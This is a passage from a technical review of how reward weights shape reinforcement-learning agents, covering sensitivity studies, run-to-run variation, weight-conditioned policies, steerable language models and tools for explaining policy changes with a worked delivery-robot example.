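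Without an effort penalty, changing the distance weight from 0.1 to 10 made hardly any difference to success. The authors describe this range as three orders of magnitude, but the listed values span a factor of 100. Every bonus weight from 0.5 to 100 gave 100% success, but at 0.25 the arm approached buttons without pressing them properly. Higher bonus weights slowed learning, which converged after 12 million steps at a weight of 8, 17 million at 50 and 24 million at 100. In the robot example, a bigger lead sped learning up, so a weight's effect on training speed isn't easy to predict.

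Effort weights were riskier. Agents trained with three of the four effort measures failed the task or pressed only the nearest button when the effort weight was above 10. Low distance weights also caused failures with two of the measures, which is expected if the ratio between the distance and effort weights matters. The arm can avoid the effort penalty by staying still, like the delivery robot at a high step penalty.

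### Process models and policy collapse

Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, report much less predictable results. They trained two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automated metrics scored each diagram's syntax, readability and how closely it matched a reference diagram, and invalid diagrams received −1. The algorithm normalised rewards within groups of four, as GRPO does.

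The 48 configurations combined two models, two starting points, six rewards and two ways of generating the output. Three of the rewards gave one quality three times the weight of each of the others. On 105 test descriptions, Llama's syntax score was 0.926 with equal weights and 0.662 with extra weight on syntax. Rombach and colleagues call this policy collapse, because the model had started to produce similar, poor diagrams whatever the description. For Qwen, emphasising the match to the reference lowered the match score slightly and raised readability. Emphasising readability raised it by 0.023 but lowered syntax by 0.079.

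A change in the best policy can't explain all of these results. A best policy for the emphasised reward must score at least as high on that reward as any other policy, including the one trained with equal weights. The published averages and counts of valid diagrams are enough to check this for the models that started from fine-tuned versions.

| Model and emphasis | Equal-weight policy, scored under the emphasised reward | Policy trained on the emphasised reward |
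|---|---|---|
| Llama, syntax | 0.81 | 0.32 |
| Llama, readability | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Llama, match to reference | 0.68 | −0.40 |
| Qwen, syntax | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Qwen, readability | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen, match to reference | 0.64 | 0.48 |

In five of the six cases, the policy trained with equal weights scores higher on the emphasised reward than the policy trained with more weight on that reward. The differences for Llama are far too large to be explained by the choice of test descriptions. Training with the unequal weights failed to find a policy that scores better on its own objective, even though the equal-weight run shows that the model can learn one.

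Rombach and colleagues suggest that weighting a score heavily leaves too little useful variation when the four candidate diagrams score similarly on it. They also suggest that all three qualities depend on the same diagram structure, so trying to improve one can disrupt the others. Both explanations are plausible, but checking the first would require a record of how much each score varied within groups during training.

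Some of the study's results also weaken its advice to use equal weights by default. When training started from the original models, without fine-tuning on process diagrams, the reward that emphasised matching the reference gave the highest syntax score of all six rewards for both Llama and Qwen. For Llama, it also produced 93 valid diagrams out of 105, compared with 38 when the same reward was used after fine-tuning.

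### What separates robust from fragile cases

The arm study gives the most direct evidence that conflict between reward terms matters. Selder and colleagues tested the same distance weights with and without an effort penalty. Low weights caused outright failure only when the penalty opposed movement. With the penalty, the outcome also depended on how they measured effort, and a penalty on muscle commands alone was the least sensitive to its weight.

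Several studies show that the starting policy affects what an agent learns, though not all of them also change the reward weights. In *CAREAgent*, Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write clinical orders, with reward weights of 0.1 for format, 0.3 for reasoning and 0.6 for the answer. On one benchmark, reinforcement learning lowered the original model's F1 score, a combined measure of precision and recall, from 28.2 to 25.8. After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with the same weights raised the score from 30.0 to 31.8. These figures are averages over three runs.

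The starting policy can also determine whether a change in these weights has any effect. Hou and colleagues weight their format, reasoning and answer checks 1:3:6, and each check gives +1 or −1, so a correct answer always outranks a wrong one. At 1:6:3, sound reasoning would always outrank flawed reasoning. The study uses GRPO with four samples per case. If all four have the same format and a wrong answer, but two have sound reasoning, both ratios give advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. The ratios can produce different updates only in groups where at least two of the checks vary. The starting policy influences how often that happens, so a comparison of ratios on one starting model may not hold for another.

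Heckel and colleagues found a similar dependence when they changed the weights on prompts instead of reward terms. Giving more weight to difficult prompts raised final accuracy from about 74% to 80% on an arithmetic game where the model started at 2.5%. The same change made no meaningful difference for models that already solved 30% or 40% of their problems.

The evidence on model size is weaker. Rombach and colleagues saw worse collapses in an 8-billion-parameter model than in a 14-billion-parameter one, but the two models come from different families and were trained differently. Wang compared models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters from a single family, and the prediction reward caused collapse at all three sizes.

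Training may be least predictable near a switching point, but none of these studies varied the distance to a switching point independently of other factors. The arm study fits this idea in only one setting. With one effort measure, a distance weight of 0.2 was close to the boundary between success and failure, and results varied unusually widely between runs.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

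Two of the six rewards that Rombach and colleagues tested were mathematically identical and differed only in the code that computed them, which made them an accidental test of run-to-run variation. Starting from the fine-tuned Llama, the two runs had syntax scores of 0.869 and 0.926. Starting from the original Llama, they scored 0.839 and 0.664, with 39 and 88 valid diagrams respectively. The researchers say the difference may come from implementation details or from chance in training. Either way, the 0.175 gap between the runs from the original Llama is two-thirds the size of the drop they attribute to emphasising syntax.

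Their significance tests don't account for this variation between runs. They compare two trained models across the test descriptions, so a small p-value shows that the models differ, not that the weights caused the difference. After fine-tuning, the test gives p < 0.00002 even for the two models trained with identical rewards. Xu's comparison of Qwen2.5-VL models has the same weakness because it included no repeated runs.

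A standard power calculation gives the number of runs needed for each weighting:

n ≈ 16 (s/δ)²

Here s is the standard deviation between seeds, and δ is the difference that the experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting at the 5% significance level. After a correction for small samples, detecting a difference of s takes about 17 runs per weighting, a difference of 2s about 6, and a difference of s/2 about 64. The standard deviation estimated from the two fine-tuned Llama runs is roughly 0.04, though one pair gives only a crude estimate. With that value, detecting a change of 0.05 in the syntax score would take 10 or 11 runs per weighting.

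This formula suits scores that vary smoothly around an average. When some runs collapse and others succeed, counting collapses is better. Wang trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same prediction task, with the predictions as a separate training loss instead of a reward. Two of the three seeds collapsed, while the third gave Wang's best result from real prediction data. With three seeds per weighting, even three collapses against none gives p = 0.1 in Fisher's exact test, the usual test for such small counts. Four against none gives p = 0.03, so even the clearest possible contrast needs at least four seeds per weighting to reach p < 0.05. Showing that a weighting is safe takes more runs, because three without a collapse are still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Ten such runs lower that limit to 26%.

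## Policies that accept new weights without retraining

An owner who wants the delivery robot to hurry this afternoon can't wait for a new training run. Several methods do the training in advance, so a user can change a weight and see different behaviour at once.

### A library of policies

The simplest method is to train several policies beforehand and store each one with its value vector. When the weights change, the agent takes the dot product of the new weights with each value vector and uses the policy that scores highest. If the owner sets wT = 1.5 and wB = 5, staying scores 0, the short route scores 10 − 3 − 5 = 2 and the long route scores 10 − 9 = 1, so the robot takes the short route. This choice is always optimal if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, which contains a best policy for every weighting.

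These value vectors describe whole trips from the Dock, so they can lead to the wrong choice if the weights change mid-trip. Suppose the owner sets wT = 1.7 and wB = 7 when the robot is already at the Fork. From the Dock, staying scores 0, the long route −0.2 and the short route −0.4, so the library selects staying, which isn't possible at the Fork. From the Fork, the long route scores 1.5 and the short route 1.3, so the robot should finish the delivery by the long route. To calculate scores from wherever it is, the robot needs a vector for each action in each state.

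### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

Successor features are vectors of this kind. For a policy π, they list the expected total of each reward term after the agent takes action a in state s and follows π from then on:

ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + … ]

Here φₜ is the list of reward-term values t steps later. The Q-value under any weights w is the dot product of w and the successor features, w·ψ^π(s, a). Their definition has the same form as a Bellman equation, with a list of terms in place of the reward, so an agent can learn them with the usual algorithms.

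With successor features for several policies, the agent can do more than choose one of them. Generalised policy improvement scores every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest score:

π(s; w) = argmax over a of [ max over i of w·ψ^πᵢ(s, a) ]

Suppose the robot has stored only "short" and "stay", and the table for "stay" also has short as its Fork entry. At wT = 1 and wB = 5, the better of the two stored policies is "short", which earns 10 − 2 − 5 = 3. Generalised policy improvement uses the following scores instead.

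| State | First action | Stored totals (deliveries, steps, breakages) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | stay | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Dock | go | (1, 2, 1) | 3 |
| Fork | short | (1, 1, 1) | 4 |
| Fork | long | (1, 5, 0) | 5 |

The robot goes to the Fork, takes the long route and earns 4, although neither stored policy takes that route. But the method needs an accurate vector for taking the long route at the Fork, so the robot must have tried that action during training.

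Alegre and colleagues credit Barreto and colleagues (2017) with the theorem that the combined policy is at least as good as every stored policy, in every state. The argument takes three steps:

1. Let M(s, a) be the highest Q-value that any stored policy gives to action a in state s.
2. Taking a and then collecting the highest M in the next state is worth at least as much as taking a and continuing with any one stored policy. Its value is therefore at least M(s, a).
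3. Apply the same comparison to the next step, and the one after that. Each time, actual rewards from the combined policy replace part of M, and the total never falls.

The combined policy can still be suboptimal. If only the long route is stored, the robot repeats the mistake from the first section and stays at the Dock at wT = 2 and wB = 5, because the score for going is based on continuing by the long route. Alegre and colleagues prove that the combined policy is optimal for every weighting if the library is a convex coverage set, and they bound the loss when the set is incomplete.

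The improvement from combining stored policies can also guide further training. *Sample-Efficient Multi-Objective Learning via Generalized Policy Improvement Prioritization* (Alegre, Bazzan and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that trains next at the corner weight where this improvement over the best single policy is largest. If a robot has stored "short" and "stay", with wB = 5 and wT between 0 and 3, the corner weights are at wT = 0, 2.5 and 3. Combining the two policies gains 5 points at wT = 0 and nothing at the other two, so the robot trains next at wT = 0, where it finds the long route. This method ranks corners by an improvement the agent can already achieve, whereas optimistic linear support ranks them by the most an undiscovered policy could add.

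### Networks that take the weights as an input

A single neural network can replace the library if it receives the weights as an input alongside the state. The conditioned network in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) outputs a vector of expected totals for each action, and the agent takes the action whose vector scores highest under the current weights. The agent stores the reward terms separately, so one trip can train the network for many weightings.

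The network would overfit to the current weights if it trained only on them, so training adds two losses for each stored transition, one for the current weights and one for a random earlier setting. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023), a survey, compares this to hindsight experience replay, in which an agent learns from an old attempt as if it had been pursuing a different goal.

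Many later methods draw a new weighting at random for each episode, usually from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1. If the draw is uniform and there are k reward terms, a given weight exceeds t with probability (1 − t)^(k−1). A given weight is therefore above 0.9 in only 1% of episodes with three terms, and in one episode out of 10,000 with five. A user who sets one weight close to 1 may be asking for behaviour that the network was rarely trained on.

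A network can also miss a policy that is best only in a narrow range of weights. With wB = 6.5, the short route is best when wT is between 1.625 and 1.75. If training draws wT uniformly between 0 and 3, about 4% of episodes fall in that range, and the short route leads by at most 0.17 points there. A small error in the network's estimates is enough to make it miss the route. The lost reward is equally small, but the user never sees one of the three behaviours.

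Weights outside the training range are riskier. In *Predicting optimal value functions by interpolating reward functions*, Kusari and How (2019) trained a Gaussian process, a type of statistical model, to predict optimal values on a small grid at new weights. The training data covered rewards per step from 0 to −0.5, in increments of 0.1. The mean squared error was below 0.001 at four new settings inside that range, but rose to 0.05 at −0.6, just outside it. That is a typical error of about 0.22, when reaching the goal earns 1 point.

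Extrapolation was accurate, however, when Kusari and How varied the reward for reaching the goal. They trained on values from 1 to 5, and the error at 6 was only 0.000016. This is probably because the best policy stays the same over that range, so its value changes linearly with the reward. Testing extrapolation on one weight therefore reveals little about how well it works for the others.

Kusari and How also infer that policies change smoothly from the fact that values do. The delivery robot's sudden switch between routes is a counterexample. Near a switching point, an agent can choose the wrong action even when its value predictions are accurate.

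### How closely game agents follow their weights

Training a network on many weightings doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will follow them. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested this in Tetris, Snake and a team battle game, each with three reward terms. They trained 30 agents per game and method, chose the best performers, and ran each weight-conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weightings. For each term, they computed Spearman's rank correlation between its weight and the total the agent collected. A correlation of 1 means the total always rises with the weight, and −1 means it always falls.

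In Tetris, the correlations were 0.87 for combos, 0.73 for dropping pieces quickly and 0.70 for rotating them. In the battle game, they were 0.74 for experience points and 0.52 for the term on deaths, but only 0.06 for towers. In Snake, they were 0.96 for the term on deaths, −0.16 for food and −0.66 for corpses, so a user who raised the weight on corpses would usually have got less of what that term rewards.

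De las Heras Molins and colleagues suggest that weak and negative correlations may come from the reward design, the training or the structure of the game. A weak correlation is possible even with perfect training, because a term may have little room to change. The strongly negative correlation in Snake probably means that the training failed to find the best policies. If every policy were the best for its weights, raising one weight while keeping the ratio of the others fixed could never lower that weight's term, so the correlation over evenly spread weightings should be zero or positive.

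Standard scores for these agents can hide such failures. Hypervolume measures the size of the region of possible outcomes that an agent's results dominate, and a higher value is better. In Snake, an ordinary agent that received no weights had a hypervolume of 1.17, higher than the weight-conditioned agent's 1.02. Expected utility, another common score, takes the best available result for each weighting, even if the agent produced it under different weights.

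The researchers also changed the weights during a game of Tetris. For 500 steps, the agent played with equal weights on combos and quick drops. They then moved all the weight to rotation, and after a short delay the agent began to rotate pieces much more often. The researchers attribute the delay to the network's memory of earlier steps. This single illustrative game shows that a switch can work during play, but not how reliably it works.

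### Sliders that set the behaviour itself

Users may find it easier to specify a behaviour directly than to choose a weight for it. *Online Behavior Modification for Expressive User Control of RL-Trained Robots* (Sheidlower, Murdock and colleagues, 2024) presents ACORD (Adjustable Control of RL Dynamics), a method that lets them do this with sliders. Each slider ranges from 0 to 1 and controls one feature of the robot's movement, such as its speed. During training, a second network predicts the slider's value from the movement alone. The robot gets more reward when the prediction is accurate, so it learns to move in a recognisably different way at each setting. It loses reward for failing the task or making no progress.

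Training changes the sliders at random about twice per episode, so the robot learns to adjust partway through a task. In a walking simulation with sliders for speed and body angle, the robot avoided crashing in about 94% of runs across many settings.

The researchers then asked 24 people to paint with a robot arm and analysed the data from 23 of them. The arm traced a house or a heart while the participant set the height and angle of the brush with two sliders. Everyone also tried two alternatives, which were choosing one of six fixed styles before the arm started and steering the brush with a controller while the robot helped (shared autonomy).

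With ACORD, 82% of participants agreed that they had control over the robot, compared with 73% for shared autonomy and 30% for the fixed styles. Participants clearly preferred ACORD to the fixed styles, but the study doesn't establish that they preferred it to shared autonomy. The fixed styles required less mental effort and produced the most consistent shapes. ACORD was more consistent than shared autonomy overall, although shared autonomy was more consistent on the house shape.

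The study is good evidence that people can use and enjoy real-time control over a trained policy, but much weaker evidence about reward weights, because ACORD's sliders set targets for behaviour rather than reward weights. ACORD's training also encourages each feature to change steadily across its slider's range. By contrast, a slider for the delivery robot's step penalty would have no visible effect between 0 and 1.25 at wB = 5, and moving it past 1.25 would make the robot break a vase.

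### Planning again with a learned model

An agent can also learn a model of its environment that predicts the next state from the current state and action, then use it to plan a new policy whenever the weights change. An accurate model works for every weighting, because changing the weights doesn't change how the environment responds. But designers sometimes need a model simple enough for people to inspect, and a simple model has to get some things wrong.

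The usual way to train a model of the environment is to minimise its prediction errors, whether or not they affect decisions. Decision-focused learning instead chooses the model whose plans earn the most reward in the real environment. This can produce better plans from a simple model, but it also fits the model to one reward.

In *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with an agent that moves along two axes. A real move covers 1.5 units on the first axis and 5 on the second, but the model has to use the same length for both. The training reward depends only on the first axis, so decision-focused learning learns a length near 1.5. The user then gives some weight to a second reward, which rises along the second axis up to a cliff at 13. When the agent is at 10 on the second axis, the model predicts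 that another move will take it to 11.5, but the move takes it to 15, over the cliff.

Minimising prediction error gives a length of 3.25, the average of the two lengths. That model would correctly predict the danger at 10, but it would also predict that the first move along the first axis goes past 2.5, where the reward drops, when the real move stops at 1.5.

Several models often do equally well under the training reward. Among the models that reach a required return under the training weights, robust decision-focused learning looks for the one with the highest average return across the weights users might choose later. The designer supplies only the range of those weights. The algorithm plans a policy for each point on a grid over that range, tests each policy in a simulator of the real environment, and adjusts the model to raise the average return.

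Sharma and colleagues tested the method on a cancer treatment simulator, with one reward for shrinking the tumour and another that penalised drug concentration. With only four to six doses, plans from the robust model reduced tumour diameter by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. With more doses, both reduced it by about 50%. The robust model also had the highest estimated returns across different weightings on hospital records of patients with low blood pressure, but the researchers based those estimates on past treatment decisions and did not try the policies on patients.

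A model can produce better plans even when its predictions are less accurate. In the cancer simulator, the typical error in predicted drug concentration was 0.14 for the model trained on prediction and 1.70 for the robust one. The robust model overestimates later concentrations when the level is already high, which makes the planner hold back doses. This weakens one argument for simple models, because a doctor who inspects the model could mistake a useful bias for a fact about the drug.

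How quickly a new weighting takes effect depends on the planner. Planning took less than a second for the linear cancer model, but a deep Q-network, which learns Q-values with a neural network, would have taken hours.

### Steerable language models

Similar methods let users adjust language models. Aggarwal and Welleck's length-control method puts the requested length in the prompt. Like ACORD's slider settings, that length is a target for the behaviour, and the weight on the length penalty stays fixed.

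Rewarded Soups trains a separate model for each reward and then averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. A new weighting needs no further training, but a model with parameters halfway between those of two others is not guaranteed to behave halfway between them.

Preference-conditioned training puts the weights in the prompt. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model this way in *One Model for All*, using Multi-Objective Control (MOC). Training used 11 settings of the two weights, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The model maximised a weighted sum of rewards but incurred a penalty if its average rewards were too far from the weights. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, for example, the penalty pulled the two average rewards towards 0.3 and 0.7.

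The penalty makes the weights partly a target, which helps produce balanced outcomes that a weighted sum does not favor. In a simulation by He and colleagues, a fisherman can catch fish or gather wood. Agents trained on weighted sums mostly concentrated on one of the two, while the MOC agent produced mixtures close to the requested ones.

He and colleagues tested the language models on two pairs of qualities, humour with helpfulness and harmlessness with helpfulness. They ranked the outputs by the balance between the two average scores and used Kendall's tau to compare this order with the order of the requested weights. Tau is 1 when every pair of settings is in the right order and −1 when every pair is reversed. The last column of the table gives the average distance between a method's results at different weights, so a higher number means the weights made more difference.

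| Method | Kendall's tau, humour and helpfulness | Kendall's tau, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average distance between results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.31 |
| Separate model for each weighting | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

RiC (Rewards-in-Context) puts target reward scores in the prompt and trains the model on example answers, without reinforcement learning. The last row covers only five weightings, so a perfect ordering in that row is weaker evidence.

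He et al. describe MOC's lead over merging in tau as significant, but it is small. Eleven settings make 55 pairs, so a tau of 0.96 means only one pair was out of order. The difference in range is larger, with MOC's results spread about 50% further apart than those of the merged models. Tau doesn't measure this spread, because the results can be in the right order even when a model barely responds to its reward weights.

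Reward models, not people, scored the answers, so the test doesn't show that readers would notice the changes. He and colleagues also tried weights absent from training and saw no obvious loss of performance. These weights all lay between settings used in training, which included both extremes, so the test covers only interpolation. The results also can't be compared directly with those for Snake, where the agents had three terms and each term had its own correlation.

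Numerical weights are a fairly loose request, and models may follow more specific requests less well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) introduces SteerEval, a benchmark for steering models toward features of language or personality, specified at several levels of detail. The steering methods it tests become less effective as the request becomes more specific. The benchmark covers one feature at a time in single-turn prompts, so it doesn't measure how well a model balances competing requests.

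Developers can also make the reward model adjustable. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes one that takes example judgements as input. As the share of examples favouring an answer over a refusal rose from 0 to 1, the reward model became more accurate on requests that deserve an answer and less accurate on those that deserve a refusal. With one of the paper's two base models, some mixtures gave high accuracy on both. Adjusting the reward model doesn't by itself change what a language model writes. A developer still has to train the language model on the new scores or use them to choose among candidate answers.

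## Reading the action table before and after an edit

An owner who changes a weight gets a new policy, whether the robot retrains or switches to a stored one. If the policy is small enough to write out, the simplest check is to compare the old and new action tables. When the vase penalty stays at 7 and the step penalty rises from 1 to 2, both entries change, but the robot breaks no vases because it no longer reaches the Fork.

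With the vase penalty at 5, the same edit changes only the Fork row, but the robot now breaks a vase on every trip. The number of changed rows is therefore a poor measure of how much the behaviour has changed.

### What to record beside each action

A more useful comparison also gives each action's lead over the runner-up and the number of times the robot visits each state per trip. With the vase penalty at 7, the table becomes:

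| State | Action before | Action after | Lead before | Lead after | Visits before | Visits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | go | stay | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fork | long | short | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Visit counts show exactly how much each changed row contributes to the change in return. Under the new weights,

new return − old return = Σ n(s) [Q(s, new action) − Q(s, old action)]

Here n(s) is the number of visits to state s per trip under the new policy, and the Q-values are for taking the action once and then following the old policy. At wT = 2, staying at the Dock gains 2 points over leaving by the long route. Taking the short route at the Fork gains 1 point over the long one, but the robot never visits the Fork, so the whole 2-point improvement comes from the Dock. With the vase penalty at 5, the whole improvement comes from the Fork.

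Visit counts depend on where trips begin, so they should come from the conditions in which the robot will work. For example, if staff carry the robot to the Fork and start it there on one trip in 20, the new policy breaks a vase on 5% of trips.

The table should also mark ties by listing every best action. At wT = 1.75, for example, the two routes are equally good at the Fork, so a program that prints one action per row could print either. If the old and new lists share an action, a change in the printed action may only reflect how the program breaks ties. Learned Q-values seldom tie exactly, so it is safer to treat the top actions as possibly tied when their Q-values differ by less than the likely estimation error.

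A row can also be wrong because the agent has barely trained on it since the edit. In the first section, a robot that kept its old Q-values was retrained at wT = 2 and stopped leaving the Dock after five trips. Just before its last choice at the Fork, it estimated both routes at 1.25, although the correct values were 1 for short and 0 for long. Taking the short route would lower that route's estimate to 1.125 and leave the row reading "long" from then on, while taking the long route would leave it reading "short". The entry therefore depends on how the robot broke a single tie, and a count of visits since the edit would help the reader spot this.

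### Splitting Q-values by reward term

The action table shows that the robot switched routes, and splitting each Q-value by reward term shows why. These are the totals from the Fork with the vase penalty at 7:

| Action | Step penalty | Delivery | Steps | Breakages | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| long | 1 | 10 | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| short | 1 | 10 | −1 | −7 | 2 |
| long | 2 | 10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
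| short | 2 | 10 | −2 | −7 | 1 |

Both routes earn the same 10 points for the delivery, so that term can't affect the choice. The long route saves 7 points on the vase at either step penalty. It loses 4 more points for steps than the short route at the lower penalty and 8 more at the higher one.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that such explanations may help lay people understand an agent's objectives, but that people need more before they can act on them. At the Fork, the owner also needs to know that the long route leads by 7 − 4wT, so it stays the better route if they set the step penalty below 1.75.

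The split is harder to interpret at the Dock, because the value of going depends on the route the robot takes later. Going is worth 10 − 6 = 4 before the edit and 10 − 4 − 7 = −1 afterwards. The loss from breakages rises from 0 to 7, although nobody changed the vase penalty. To separate the two causes, the owner can score the old route with the new weights, which gives 10 − 12 = −2. The higher step penalty lowers the value of going by 6 points, and the change of route raises it by 1.

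Q-values can also be split by time. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) proposes estimating the reward at each future step. At wT = 1, the long route's 5 points from the Fork come from four steps worth −1 each and a final step worth 9, while the short route's 2 points all come in one step. This split would help someone changing the discount factor, since discounting reduces the long route's delivery reward more.

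### The same split in a neural network

A neural network can learn these separate totals if it has one output for each reward term. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, show how to add these outputs to actor-critic methods, in which one network estimates Q-values and another learns the policy. Each output trains on its own term, and the policy trains on the weighted sum of the outputs.

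Learning a separate value for each reward term is harder than learning a single value. Across eight simulated control tasks, a simple version of soft actor-critic that learned separate values performed clearly worse than the standard algorithm. A version with two corrections slightly outperformed the standard algorithm overall. One correction changed how the algorithm guards against overestimated values, and the other reduced conflicts between the updates for different reward terms.

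MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each term's influence on a decision, which can be small even when the term's value is large. For continuous actions such as motor forces, they calculate how much the direction of policy improvement changes when they remove a term. At the Fork, we can remove a term and check whether the robot's best action changes. At wT = 1, removing the breakage term changes it from long to short, while removing the step term has no effect. At wT = 2, removing the step term changes it from short to long, and removing the breakage term has no effect. Removing the delivery term never changes the best action, although its value is the largest in the table.

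The researchers used this measure to guide a weight edit. A simulated two-legged robot on an obstacle course often learned to stand still, and early in training the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward. They set the weight on the falling penalty to 0.01 at first and raised it to 1 during training. Over ten trials, this change improved early progress and sped up learning.

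The separate value estimates for each reward term can still be wrong. In a lunar landing task, the network sometimes predicted a positive value for the crash term, which can only be zero or negative. MacGlashan and colleagues also warn that the values describe only the current policy, so reweighting them doesn't show what the agent will do after retraining.

Some designs produce totals that don't describe the current policy either. In the Hybrid Reward Architecture, each output is trained on one reward term, as if the agent would later pursue that term alone. For the delivery robot, the step output would be based on taking the short route after the Dock, while the breakage output would be based on taking the long one. At wT = 2 and wB = 7, the total for going would be 10 − 4 − 0 = 6, which no route can earn. The robot would leave the Dock, take the short route and end up with −1.

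### What people learn from the split

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested whether bar charts of separate Q-values help people who aren't AI experts. 124 participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which object it would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw the bars, another saw maps of the parts of the screen that affected the agent's values, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

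Afterwards, participants described how the agent made decisions. Those who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those who saw neither. As a group, participants who saw the bars also did significantly better than those who didn't. The results for prediction were less clear. Accuracy varied greatly from one decision to the next, and there was no evidence that any group improved with practice.

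Only eight participants noticed a flaw in the agent's values, and all eight had seen the bars. The agent predicted large penalties for damaging friendly objects even when it attacked enemies, although it seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. Anderson and colleagues attribute this to the learning algorithm, which estimated values while the agent was still exploring. A bar can therefore show a penalty that comes from random actions during training and that the trained policy rarely incurs.

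In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues came closer to testing weight edits. They trained agents with different rewards for highway driving and the video game Pacman, then asked people to identify each agent's priorities. The agents used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so the bars may not have matched the totals the agents would collect, but they still helped participants in both tasks.

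The Pacman agents show why people can't just read an agent's priorities from its weights. One agent had a weight of 1 on every term, and earned 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and between 20 and 160 for a ghost. It concentrated on normal pills because the maze contained so many.

### Tools for inspecting small policies

Q-Learning Lab, the teaching program from the first section, lets students edit four rewards and watch the Q-values change. Each grid cell contains four triangles, one per action, coloured from red for low values to green for high ones. An arrow shows the best action. A history table lists the latest 500 steps, with the Q-values before each action and whether the agent chose the action at random. Students can export the log and use it to map the agent's visits.

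The program can clear its Q-values without clearing the log, so a student can retrain with new rewards and keep the old record for comparison. But its fast training mode doesn't log steps, so visit counts from the log may be incomplete. Jueng tested the algorithm and the planned lessons in simulation, without students, so the tests don't show whether the display helps people understand an edit.

In *A Game-Based Approach for Helping Designers Learn Machine Learning Concepts*, Myers, Xie and Zhu (2020) tested their tool, QUBE, with 21 designers who had no formal training in machine learning. QUBE users build a maze, set the reward for reaching the goal and the penalty for hitting a ghost, and watch a Q-learning agent train. The tool displays four Q-values in each square and can save snapshots for comparison. The designers had up to 40 minutes to create two mazes.

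The designers' definitions of machine learning improved from an average of 1.61 to 2.26 on a scale from 0 to 4. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from answering the same question twice. Participants often didn't know which setting to change to get the behaviour they wanted. Twelve participants had trouble following the training process, and some changed the maze or settings without resetting the agent. A user who removed a ghost without resetting, for example, could see the agent still avoiding the empty square because of its old Q-values. Anyone comparing snapshots needs to know whether the agent has had time to relearn.

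*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a program that answers questions about a single policy. It displays the Q-values for each state and ranks states by the gap between the best Q-value and the average over all actions. It explains choices by fitting a decision tree that predicts the policy's action from features of the state. If a user asks why the agent didn't take another action, the program finds the most similar state where the agent does take that action and compares the tree's rules for the two states. The trees matched the policies in at least 99% of cases, but they describe when an agent takes an action, not which reward term made that action preferable.

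Ten computer science students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning compared PolicyExplainer with a text-based tool. They studied answers to three kinds of question about a simulated taxi, with three examples of each kind per tool. They rated PolicyExplainer higher for clarity, trust and mental effort. But the test ended when participants thought they understood an answer, and the researchers didn't check whether they were right. The researchers also couldn't reliably compare completion times, because some participants gave up on the text explanations.

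In a guided review, three HIV researchers also tried PolicyExplainer on a simulated drug-treatment policy while someone else operated the program. They found it easy to use. Neither study asked people to compare policies before and after an edit.

### When there are too many states for a table

The HIV task has continuous measurements, so Mishra and colleagues selected 568 important states to display. Larger tasks also require choosing what to show. The simplest method is to record sample trips under the old and new policies, but a small sample can miss rare situations. If a situation comes up on 1% of trips, a sample of 100 trips has a 37% chance of missing it. It takes 299 trips to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

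HIGHLIGHTS, a method for summarising a policy, selects the states where the choice of action matters most. In the highway task, Septon and colleagues measured this by the gap between the best and worst Q-values. They found that these summaries helped people identify an agent's priorities in Pacman, and that adding them to the reward bars helped when agents' priorities differed only slightly. But a summary of one policy may leave out the states that an edit affects, because an agent may choose the same action before and after the edit even in states where the choice matters a great deal.

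A more direct approach is to have a program compute both policies' actions at each state on a sample trip and save the states where they differ. With the delivery robot's vase penalty at 7, trips under the new policy show a difference only at the Dock. Trips under the old policy also show one at the Fork, which the robot no longer reaches. Sampling trips from both policies and recording which one reached each state keeps the reader from mistaking the difference at the Fork for a change in the robot's usual behaviour.

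### Can people tell whether an update helped?

Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, tested how well people judge a changed policy. They recruited 308 people online and analysed data from 280. Participants watched an agent collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid, then corrected its moves. A program searched a set of policies trained with different reward weights and proposed the one that best matched the corrections as a replacement. The participant could accept or reject it, and the process repeated for five rounds.

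One group saw the old and new policies on the board they had just corrected. Another saw them on a random board, and a third saw them on the board where the two policies' scores differed most. A control group saw no comparison and received every update automatically.

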